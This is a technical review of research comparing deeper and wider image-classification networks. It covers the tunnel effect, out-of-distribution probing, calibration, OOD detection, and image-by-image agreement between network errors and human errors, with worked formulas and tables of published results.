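The 95% threshold also obscures how much the tunnel layers improve accuracy. If a ResNet-34 had a final accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10, its tunnel would start where the probe reaches 88.4%. The later layers would then cut the error rate from 11.6% to 7%, removing about 40% of the remaining errors. The results on prediction depth suggest that many of the corrected images would be hard ones.

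### Neural collapse

The usual explanation for the tunnel is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the last layer's responses to images of the same class shrink towards their average, while the averages of different classes move apart until they are equally spaced. Other researchers have since found a milder version in earlier layers.

Ten equally spaced points, one for each class, fit into nine dimensions, so a layer with 512 channels can end up using only about nine independent directions. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which each layer's responses varied noticeably. In the fully connected networks and VGGs, this number fell across the tunnel's layers to roughly the number of classes. In a VGG-19, they also saw responses to images of the same class move closer together while the classes moved apart.

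Collapse suits the training task because it leaves wide gaps between the classes, but it is bad for telling new classes apart. A CIFAR-10 network has to give every dog the same label. If a layer responds to all dogs in the same way, it has discarded the information about their ears, coats and sizes, and no probe on that layer can separate beagles from poodles.

Neural collapse describes what happens in the tunnel better than it explains why. Papyan and colleagues saw neural collapse at the end of training. In the VGG-19, however, the number of directions in the deeper layers dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there, so a slow, late collapse can't have caused the drop. ResNets also kept more directions than VGGs and still lost OOD accuracy.

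### Which conditions strengthen the tunnel

All of these networks were trained on 32 × 32-pixel images, mostly in ten classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), Harun, Lee and colleagues tested whether the tunnel appears under other conditions. They trained 64 networks, mostly on 100 ImageNet classes, and used 8,604 probes to test them on eight other datasets, including images of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets.

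They measured the tunnel by the damage to OOD accuracy:

share retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

Here the last layer is the one just before the network's own classifier. If the best probe for flowers scores 60% and the one on the last layer scores 45%, the network has retained 75% of the best probe's accuracy. The percentage retained is a better measure than the 95% rule, which can put the start of the tunnel in the wrong place. In one 17-layer VGG, OOD accuracy began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the training classes didn't reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14.

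Harun and colleagues call a tunnel strong if the network retains less than 80% on average. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, 13 had medium ones, 8 had weak ones and 4 had practically none. To find out what affects tunnel strength, they compared networks in pairs. The table gives the effect of each change as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random result from the better group is better than one from the worse group, minus the chance of the reverse. A value of 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation.

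| Change | Share retained | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 100 training classes (CIFAR) | 36% → 73% | 0.76 |
| From 11 to 17 layers (VGG) | 89% → 69% | 0.54 |
| Removing the first two steps that shrink the grid (VGG) | 65% → 84% | 0.53 |
| Randomly cropping and flipping the training images | 64% → 78% | 0.37 |
| From 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 filters in the first layer | 77% → 67% | 0.31 |
| From 32-pixel to 224-pixel images | 69% → 78% | 0.20 |

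Depth has one of the largest effects here, but going from 11 to 17 layers also doubled the number of parameters. The filter comparison is even less controlled, because it is between a VGG and a ResNet. Harun and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all the results together. In that model, the number of classes had the largest effect on the share retained. Greater depth was somewhat harmful, and overparameterisation, which Masarczyk and colleagues had linked to longer tunnels, had a minor effect. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer had the least effect.

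The number of classes matters more than the number of images. Trained on 10,000 images in total, an 11-layer VGG retained 30% with 10 classes, 69% with 50 and 80% with 100. Increasing the images per class from 100 to 700 while keeping 100 classes made little difference. Collapse would explain this, since a network that must separate 100 classes can't discard as many details as one that separates ten.

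Retaining a high share isn't always a good sign, because the network may have learned little to begin with. The VGG that retained 80% classified only about 30% of ordinary test images correctly.

Networks trained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes mostly avoid the problem. A ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B each retained 96%. ResNet-50 retained 82%, which Harun and colleagues describe as a weak tunnel, although it counts as medium on their scale. Depth alone doesn't explain the difference, because ConvNeXt-B has 36 blocks and ResNet-50 has 16. ResNet-50's loss was concentrated in a few datasets. It retained more than 99% on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, but only 74% on bird species, 66% on flowers and 37% on aircraft types, where a probe relies most on small differences between similar things.

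The two studies also differ on how specialised the tunnel is. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they combined the extractor from the first stage of training with the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first five classes hardly changed (92.0% before, 92.5% after). Harun and colleagues did the same with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 74% to 54%. With more classes to separate, the late layers apparently learn something specific to those classes.

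### Familiar classes in unfamiliar images

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, kept the classes the same and changed the images. They froze the weights of trained networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer. Their datasets included Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear over water; CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare; and MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several misleading clues at once.

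They trained the classifiers in two ways. The first used the network's original training images, with their misleading patterns. The second used separate images in which every combination, such as a waterbird on land, was equally common. The table gives accuracy on the combination each classifier handled worst:

| Dataset | Original images: last layer, best earlier layer | Balanced images: last layer, best earlier layer |
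|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4%, 87.1% | 92.9%, 93.0% |
| CelebA | 56.0%, 82.0% | 88.6%, 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8%, 46.0% | 76.4%, 79.6% |

The earlier layers did far better than the last layer with the original images, but only slightly better with balanced ones. The last layer must therefore still have contained most of the information needed to recognise a waterbird on land. However, it had made the misleading clue easier to use, and a classifier trained on skewed data relied on that clue.

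Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer may be overspecialised because the network has memorised the rare training images, much as Sagawa and colleagues argued. They measured the distance from new images to training images of the same kind, relative to the distances among the training images. For the rare combinations, this relative distance was usually largest in the last layer.

In other cases, the last layer does seem to have lost useful information. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, a classifier using an earlier layer of a ResNet beat one using the last layer by 16.8 points, even when both had been trained on OOD images.

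The gains were smaller on corrupted and unusual images. With only the original training images, the best earlier layer added 2 to 5 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. It added 0.9 points on ImageNet-A and 0.3 on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. For the ImageNet tests, Uselis and Oh picked the best layer by its score on the test images themselves, so gains this small could be luck, and the late layers don't seem to be what makes ImageNet-A hard.

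Even the larger gains required some OOD images, which the researchers used to choose the layer. The best layer was often the second-to-last, but on CelebA it was the fifth of eight.

### Vision transformers, block by block

In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) asked when the last blocks of a vision transformer are the best ones to use. They probed a ViT with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets. After the whole network was fine-tuned on a dataset, probe accuracy on that dataset was highest at the end of the network. Without fine-tuning, the last blocks still did well on flowers but fell behind the middle blocks on images with speckle noise.

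They attribute the decline to the distance between the pre-training images and the new ones. However, they did not measure that distance directly. They ranked the datasets by how well the network performed after further training, so a dataset could rank as distant just because its images were hard to classify.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran a better controlled test. They trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on versions corrupted at three levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, the best-performing block was earlier in the network. Because the classes stayed the same and the researchers controlled the severity, this is good evidence that the last blocks are less robust to strong corruption than earlier ones.

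In their wider survey of 15 models, from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 18 datasets, the last blocks did better. The best place to attach a probe was still most often in the final block, but usually not at its output. Within each block, a transformer expands every patch's list of numbers, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function, and then compresses the list. Probing the expanded list just after the nonlinear function gave the best result for 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset.

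Part of the apparent loss over many layers therefore occurs within a single block. Moving the probe from the final block's output to that block's expanded list achieved 42% of the improvement available from the best location anywhere in the network, while using the best block output achieved 32%. The expanded list's greater length can't fully explain its advantage, because in the smaller study, the equally long list from just before the nonlinear rule did only about as well as the ordinary output on corrupted images.

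The amount of pre-training also matters. On average, using the best location removed 15.7% of the errors for the original ViTs, but only 7.6% for DINOv3, which was pre-trained on the most tokens (image patches). Model size had no significant effect. The larger models in most of these families have both more and wider blocks, so there is no sign that deeper transformers lose more at the end.

### Would a shallower network have done better?

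A fall in probe accuracy over the last six layers of a 17-layer network doesn't show that an 11-layer network would have been better. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the first 11 layers of the deep network differ from those of a network trained with only 11.

Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter versions of VGG-19, which were about as accurate as the full network if they had at least as many layers as its extractor. But the researchers tested only ordinary accuracy and how much the networks forgot when they learned new classes.

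Harun and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison because they trained a shallower and a deeper version of each design and probed both on the same eight datasets. The table lists the shallower network first. The approximate accuracy at the best layer is the last-layer accuracy on each dataset divided by the share retained, then averaged across the datasets.

| Networks | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | OOD accuracy, last layer | OOD accuracy, best layer |
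|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 11 and 17 layers | 32 pixels, unaltered | 52.2%, 52.0% | 36.7%, 22.4% | 45%, 44% |
| ResNet-18 and -34 | 224 pixels, unaltered | 68.8%, 68.9% | 40.3%, 35.9% | 48%, 53% |
| VGG, 11 and 17 layers | 224 pixels, cropped and flipped | 83.0%, 86.3% | 53.9%, 51.9% | 55%, 57% |
| ResNet-18 and -34 | 224 pixels, cropped and flipped | 81.7%, 83.1% | 53.4%, 51.1% | 59%, 62% |
| ViT, 12 and 18 blocks | 224 pixels, cropped and flipped | 60.7%, 70.2% | 45.8%, 50.0% | 49%, 53% |

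At the last layer, the shallower network did better on the other datasets in 12 of the 14 pairs that Harun and colleagues trained on the 100 ImageNet classes. The exceptions were the two pairs of transformers trained on cropped and flipped images, where the deeper network had also trained for longer. General quality can't explain the result in the first two rows, because the networks in each pair have the same ordinary accuracy. With thumbnails, the shallower VGG led by 14 points.

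At their best layers (last column), however, the deeper networks were about as good as the shallower ones in the first row and better in the other four. They extracted features that were at least as useful for new classes, then lost part of that advantage before the last layer. Someone who can choose the layer might therefore still prefer the deeper network. The deeper networks have a small unfair advantage in this column because they have more layers to choose from and the choice depends on the test results.

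These pairs also can't separate the effect of depth from that of size. The 17-layer VGG has 20.1 million parameters and the 11-layer one has 9.5 million. Harun and colleagues did not train an 11-layer network wide enough to have as many parameters as the 17-layer one. Such a network might have lost just as much in its last layers.

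## Whether deeper and wider networks know when they are wrong

A network that mislabels the chair on the bed does less harm if its confidence in the wrong label is low, because a program can then flag the photograph for a person to check. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The highest probability is the network's confidence in its label. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

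### Expected calibration error

A single prediction can't be 80% correct, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here *n* is the total number of images, |*B*ₘ| is the number in bin *m*, acc is the bin's accuracy and conf is its average confidence. Suppose a network labels 100 images. The first bin has 60 images with an average confidence of 90%, and the network is right on 48 of them, or 80%. The second has 40 images with an average confidence of 60%, and the network is right on 22, or 55%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

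A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a network's confidence is useful. A network that is right on 70% of images and reports 70% confidence for every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong.

### Confidence that keeps growing

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on depth, width and calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained two series of ResNets on CIFAR-100, one varying the depth with 64 filters per layer and the other varying the number of filters per layer with 14 layers. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose substantially with size in both series, even where the larger networks made fewer mistakes. The two series did not have matched parameter counts, so they don't show whether depth or width harms calibration more for a given size.

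Their explanation is based on the training loss, which for each image is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the predicted label. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the network more confident, even after it labels nearly all its training images correctly. A larger network has more capacity to do this. The extra confidence carries over to new images, including those the network labels incorrectly.

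Guo and colleagues saw signs of overconfidence while training a 110-layer ResNet. Late in training, its test loss rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They did not claim to have proved that size causes overconfidence, and other choices also affected calibration. For example, a stronger penalty on large weights improved it, and adding batch normalisation to a six-layer network made it worse.

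### Temperature scaling

Much of this overconfidence is easy to remove. Temperature scaling divides all the scores *z* by one number, *T*, before the softmax:

confidence = largest entry of softmax(*z* / *T*)

If the scores for three labels are 4, 2 and 0, the confidence is 87%. Dividing the scores by *T* = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 67%. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't change. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on images kept out of training. These images normally come from the same source as the training set.

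Guo and colleagues measured the ECE of several CIFAR-100 networks before and after scaling:

| Network | Layers | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 32 | 15.0% | 2.32% |
| DenseNet-40 | 40 | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| ResNet-110 | 110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |

Before scaling, the deep ResNet-110 and the shallower but wider Wide ResNet-32 were about equally overconfident. After scaling, ResNet-110 was better calibrated than the tiny LeNet-5. So most of ResNet-110's miscalibration was general overconfidence that a single number could correct, at least on ordinary test images.

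### Newer architectures under distribution shift

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. Vision transformers and some other recent designs were both accurate and well calibrated, so better classifiers did not generally have less reliable confidence.

Within model families, the earlier finding held in a weaker form. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, larger models usually had a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling. In one pair of ViTs, the larger model had a higher ECE than the smaller one (1.7% against 1.0%) but a lower error rate (11.8% against 19.4%).

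In two of the families, the models grow only in width, and width had opposite effects on calibration. Wider SimCLR networks, all with 50 layers, were more accurate but worse calibrated. Wider ResNeXt-101s, pre-trained on social media pictures, were both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues did not explain the difference, but it shows that width does not always harm calibration. Another family included ResNets with 50 and 101 layers, each at standard and triple width. Comparing these could have separated the effects of depth and width, but the analysis ordered them only by overall size.

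On corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, the trend reversed for most model families. As the corruption became more severe, ECE rose more slowly in the larger models, until they were better calibrated than the smaller ones. Accuracy probably explains some of this, since a network whose accuracy drops less on foggy images doesn't need to lower its confidence as much to stay calibrated.

These differences are small enough that the measurement method matters. In one comparison of ResNets, changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between accuracy and ECE. The main analysis used 100 bins of 400 images. At that size, even a perfectly calibrated network would show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about two points in a bin with 50% accuracy, and about 0.9 points in one with 95% accuracy. Chance therefore inflates the ECE of less accurate networks more, so it probably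 doesn't explain why larger models looked slightly worse on ordinary photographs.

The poorer calibration of larger networks also seems to matter little in practice. Minderer and colleagues compared a very large ResNet with a small one whose ECE was 0.9 points lower but whose error rate was 8 points higher. They assumed a user would refer the images the network was least confident about to a person, at a fixed cost per image. The large network was cheaper overall unless the user referred more than about 70% of the images.

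### Networks with too little confidence

Some newer models are underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this on ordinary ImageNet photographs for ConvNeXt and two recent transformers, BEiT and EVA. They compared these models with an older ResNet, ViT and Swin (a transformer that compares patches within local windows). ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the photographs and had an ECE of 9.4%, while the ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%.

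On ImageNetV2, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The fall may come from two errors cancelling out rather than from greater reliability. Suppose a network has 85% accuracy and 76% average confidence, and blur lowers these to 70% and 68%. The gap shrinks from nine points to two because the network's confidence fell by only eight points while its accuracy fell by 15. Minderer and colleagues saw the same effect in an earlier family of underconfident models and warned against reading it as better calibration in general.

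At the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points, because a temperature chosen on clean photographs had removed the low confidence that happened to suit corrupted ones. The newer models still had a lower ECE than the older ones after scaling, so some of their advantage seems to be real.

Depth and width can't explain all of the difference, because the ViT and BEiT models share both, yet their ECEs moved in opposite directions on ImageNetV2. The advantage also depended on the task. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, ECE rose along with the error rate in all four. The team attributes the ImageNet result mainly to training, particularly pre-training on huge numbers of similar images.

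### Detecting images of unknown classes

Calibration assumes that one of the network's labels is correct. A network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes has no correct label for a photograph of a pangolin, so the best output is a warning that the image is outside those classes. Researchers call this OOD detection, and in most of these studies the OOD images show classes that were absent from training.

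A detector gives each image a score and flags the image if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence. The "energy" score combines all the network's raw outputs before the softmax, which keeps information about their overall size. Other detectors use the last layer's responses, for example by measuring how far an image's responses are from the average for each training class.

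Researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would ruin a network's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged.

### Detection as width and depth grow

In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks of fixed depth on CIFAR-10, varying the width from 1 to 128 channels in the first stage. They also varied the width of two kinds of transformer. They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels to make the effect of size easier to see.

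As width grew, detection typically improved, got worse around when the network was just wide enough to fit its training set, and then improved again. This is the detection version of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow.

A simplified linear classifier shows why detection is poor at intermediate network sizes. With *n* training examples and *p* adjustable weights, the effect of noise on the detection error grows in proportion to *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) when *p* is below *n*, and to *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1) when it is above. For 1,000 examples, this factor is about 1 with 500 weights, 110 with 990, and about 1 again with 2,000. Near the threshold, where *p* is close to *n*, very few solutions fit all the noisy examples, and they need extreme weights. In a small simulation, the classifier at the threshold gave extreme confidence to both familiar and unfamiliar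 inputs, and its AUC fell to about 50%.

The dip depends heavily on the wrong labels. When Ben Ammar and colleagues trained on correct ones, detection only levelled off near the threshold.

The widest networks beat the best narrow ones for some combinations of architecture and detector but not others. The table gives the AUC for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The last row comes from a separate experiment that varied depth at a fixed, narrow width.

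| Network | What grows | AUC with confidence: best small, largest | AUC with energy: best small, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | width | 71.2%, 75.4% | 67.6%, 73.6% |
| Swin | width | 61.9%, 65.4% | 55.5%, 66.9% |
| Plain convolutional network | width | 74.3%, 72.7% | 70.8%, 70.2% |
| ViT | width | 65.2%, 63.0% | 63.1%, 66.8% |
| ResNet | depth | 71.6%, 68.8% | 69.4%, 70.8% |

Extra width clearly helped ResNet-18, while extra depth brought no clear gain. But the comparison favours width, because going from 10 to 128 channels multiplies the number of weights by about 160, while going from 4 to 40 residual blocks multiplies it by only about ten. ResNet-34 also detected unfamiliar images slightly better than ResNet-18 in the width experiments, so depth may help when the network is wide enough.

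The ViT rows support opposite conclusions about width depending on which detector is used. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that such reversals are common. Simple probabilities were best for catching the network's mistakes on familiar classes. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on how the network arranged its classes internally and on how different the new images were. A study of depth or width therefore needs to test several detectors.

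### Which layers to use for detection

The last layers of some networks discard details of other datasets (the tunnel effect), so an earlier layer might be better at detecting unfamiliar images. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven types of pre-trained vision model in *Mysteries of the Deep*. They passed each layer's output through the network's final classifier, or its equivalent in models such as CLIP, and used the resulting confidence as the score for detecting unfamiliar images.

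The final layer was usually the best single choice, and the exceptions were small and inconsistent. This doesn't contradict the tunnel experiments, which trained a new probe for every layer. Here the final classifier was never trained on the earlier layers' outputs, which put those layers at a disadvantage.

Averaging the scores of several layers worked better for some models. With CLIP ViT-B/32, it cut the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 45.6% to 29.0%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Ordinary ViTs trained with labels gained almost nothing. Meza De la Jara and colleagues suggest that CLIP's layers differ more from one another while still often agreeing on the label, so each adds information. For the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, which has twice as many blocks, averaging too many layers made detection worse, so having more layers is apparently not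 an advantage in itself.

### Accuracy, calibration and detection can come apart

A network can be good at one of three things without being good at the others: labeling foggy photographs accurately, having confidence that matches its accuracy on them, and detecting images of unknown classes. Temperature scaling, for example, changes calibration without changing any labels. In Ben Ammar and colleagues' experiments, the widest ViT was about 11% less accurate than the best narrow one, but its energy score detected unfamiliar images better.

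Even when depth and width stay the same, differences in training can also make a network more accurate without making it better at detecting out-of-distribution images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested 21 detectors on 54 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. Higher accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably bring better detection.

Networks that are better at detecting unfamiliar classes may be worse at learning them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment in which Harun and colleagues controlled the strength of neural collapse, the tight clustering of each class in the last layer. Stronger collapse improved detection but made the features less useful on OOD data. Tight clusters may make a pangolin easier to notice among cats and dogs but lose details that help with new classes.

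## How the errors of networks compare with human errors

A network and a group of people can each recognise three quarters of a set of blurred photographs and still fail on different ones. If the network fails mainly on pictures that people also find hard, it may be using similar clues. If it fails on pictures that people find easy, it is probably using different clues, and its users will have trouble guessing when it will be wrong. Researchers tell these cases apart by giving people and networks the same images and comparing their answers image by image.

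### Error consistency

The simplest comparison is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. That share is misleading by itself, because accurate observers agree on most images whether or not their errors overlap. Two observers who are each right on 95% of the images agree on 90% of them even if they never fail on the same one.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. They call the result error consistency:

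κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). A kappa of 0 means that the observers agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly, a network labels 70 correctly, and on 70 images they are either both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 56 images and both wrong on 6, so the expected agreement is 62%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.21. The person and the network are both wrong on 10 images, compared with the 6 expected by chance.

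Shared errors don't prove a shared method, since a person and a network could both fail on dark pictures for unrelated reasons. A kappa near zero is stronger evidence that the methods differ, because observers who used the same method would tend to fail on the same images. Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a network calls it a bottle, the two still count as agreeing.

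### Why accuracy limits kappa

In the example, the network makes 30 errors and the person makes 20. Even if the network failed on every image that the person failed on, they would still disagree on the network's other ten errors. Their agreement therefore can't exceed 90%, which limits kappa to 0.74. The table shows the maximum kappa between the same person and networks of different accuracy.

| Person's accuracy | Network's accuracy | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible kappa |
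|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 70% | 62% | 90% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 95% | 77% | 85% | 0.35 |

Kappa removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, but a network that is much more or less accurate than people still can't have a high kappa. If extra layers raised a network's accuracy from 50% to 70%, its kappa could rise simply because the highest possible value had risen. As with robustness, the fairest comparison is between a deep and a wide network of equal accuracy.

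### Networks fail together

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that most later experiments follow. Viewers saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a scrambled pattern, and picked one of 16 everyday categories, such as bear, clock or truck. The short display limits feedback between brain areas, which makes the comparison fairer to feed-forward networks, where each layer only passes its output onward. To get the networks' answers in the same 16 categories, the researchers added up each network's probabilities for the ImageNet classes that matched each category.

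"Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks" (Geirhos et al., 2018) used 82,880 human judgments to compare people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet on images altered in twelve ways. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better on low-contrast images and much better on noisy, blurred and rotated ones.

As the images got harder, people went on using all 16 categories about equally often, while the answers of all three networks became concentrated in a few. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 labelled nearly every image "bottle", so its 152 layers did not prevent this.

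The 2020 experiment compared 16 convolutional networks with ten people on line drawings, black silhouettes and cue-conflict images. A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. On these images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person, and 0.080 between the eight-layer AlexNet and a person.

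Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed more with people on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings. People labelled 75% of the silhouettes correctly and the networks averaged 54%, which would limit kappa to about 0.56 for a typical pair of a person and a network. More accurate networks may have agreed more with people partly because their maximum possible kappa was higher.

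In all three experiments, networks agreed with each other more than people did. The highest kappa for any pair was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have very different depths and patterns of connection. Geirhos and colleagues found high values for most pairs, including networks from different families. Nguyen and colleagues found that deep and wide networks tend to miss different images. These findings are compatible because two designs can differ reliably on some images while sharing most of their errors.

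### What more training data changed

By 2021, networks trained on much larger collections had caught up with people in accuracy, but their errors still differed from people's. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, collecting 85,120 human judgments. The best networks matched or beat people on most sets, though people again had only 200 milliseconds to look at each image.

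The table gives each network's average accuracy on the altered images and its average kappa with people. SWSL and BiT-M are methods of training on large image collections, and Noisy Student is a very large convolutional network trained partly on labels that another network produced.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
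| ResNet-50, BiT-M | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Across all 52 networks, those with larger training sets tended to have higher kappa and higher accuracy, but the table has clear exceptions. Training a ResNet-50 on 940 million images raised its accuracy by 12 points but barely changed its kappa. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy but agreed with people less than an ordinary ResNet-50 did.

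These averages combine two patterns. On five of the sets (sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than the networks, and a network's accuracy predicted its kappa almost perfectly. On the other twelve, the networks were more accurate than people, and kappa did not rise with further gains in accuracy. Part of this difference may arise because the ceiling on kappa rises as a network's accuracy approaches that of people and falls as it moves further above it.

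CLIP's lead is harder to explain. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether it came from better labels, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. They used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this did not improve robustness. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method also did poorly, so CLIP's lead seems to depend on combining that method with a vision transformer.

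The choice of training images seems to matter more than their number. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* compares the errors of a standard ResNet-50 with those of several other networks. On line drawings, its kappa was 0.68 with VGG-16 but only 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with textures taken from paintings. On sketches the values were 0.74 and 0.44, though on silhouettes they were nearly equal. A likely reason is that networks trained on the same photographs pick up the same misleading clues, whatever their architecture.

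Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, extended the comparison to 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. In the experiment with black and white noise specks, kappa on distorted photographs averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. Some pairs had only about 20 images in common, so the individual values are rough, but the difference between the averages is large.

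The five networks in that experiment also agreed little with one another, with an average kappa of at most 0.18. The networks in the 2020 result, which had all trained on ImageNet, agreed more. Here the training sets ranged from 1.3 million to 3.6 billion images, which may be why the errors were less alike.

Children also reached their robustness with much less data. SWAG, one of the five networks, was about as accurate on the distorted images as 13- to 15-year-olds, but it had been shown images about 7.2 billion times during training. Huber and colleagues estimated that a teenager has made about 779 million eye fixations, and most of those would have been on things the teenager had already seen.

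### Mild and severe distortion

Averaging over all strengths of distortion can hide changes in which networks are most like people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the data from the 2021 study using a scale of human difficulty. For each type and strength of distortion, they calculated

Δ = (average score on distorted images − average score on normal images) / (spread of scores on normal images)

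The scores are people's accuracies after a logit transformation, so a more negative Δ means people found the distorted images harder. This puts a strong blur and a slight loss of contrast on the same scale. The researchers then sorted the conditions into four groups, from practically normal to unrecognisable. In the last group, people did no better than guessing and hardly agreed with one another, so a network's disagreement with them there is weak evidence about the network.

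Models trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently similar to people in the two middle groups. Convolutional networks and vision transformers swapped order between the milder and the harder of these groups, but the direction of the swap is unclear. Convolutional networks were ahead on the milder distortions according to the abstract, but transformers were ahead according to the introduction. Either way, a study of depth that averages over all distortion strengths could miss a similar reversal.

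Xu and colleagues also counted how often two observers choose the same wrong category when both are wrong, which kappa does not measure. On the milder distortions, several networks came close to the human level on this measure, while their kappa with people stayed below the kappa between people. These networks confused categories in a fairly human way, but on different images. Conversely, a network that answers "bottle" whenever an image is too noisy could fail on the same images as people but give very different answers.

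### Depth and width in the 2021 results

The appendix to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* lists kappa for each network, so readers can compare networks that differ mainly in depth or mainly in width. SimCLR is a method of training without labels.

| Networks | What grows | Accuracy on altered images | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, -34 | depth | 52.1%, 55.3% | 0.201, 0.205 |
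| ResNet-50, -101, -152 | depth | 55.9%, 58.3%, 58.4% | 0.208, 0.192, 0.190 |
| VGG-11, -13, -16, -19 | depth | 49.8%, 49.9%, 53.0%, 54.6% | 0.193, 0.180, 0.198, 0.200 |
| DenseNet-121, -169, -201 | mainly depth | 57.6%, 61.3%, 62.1% | 0.200, 0.207, 0.212 |
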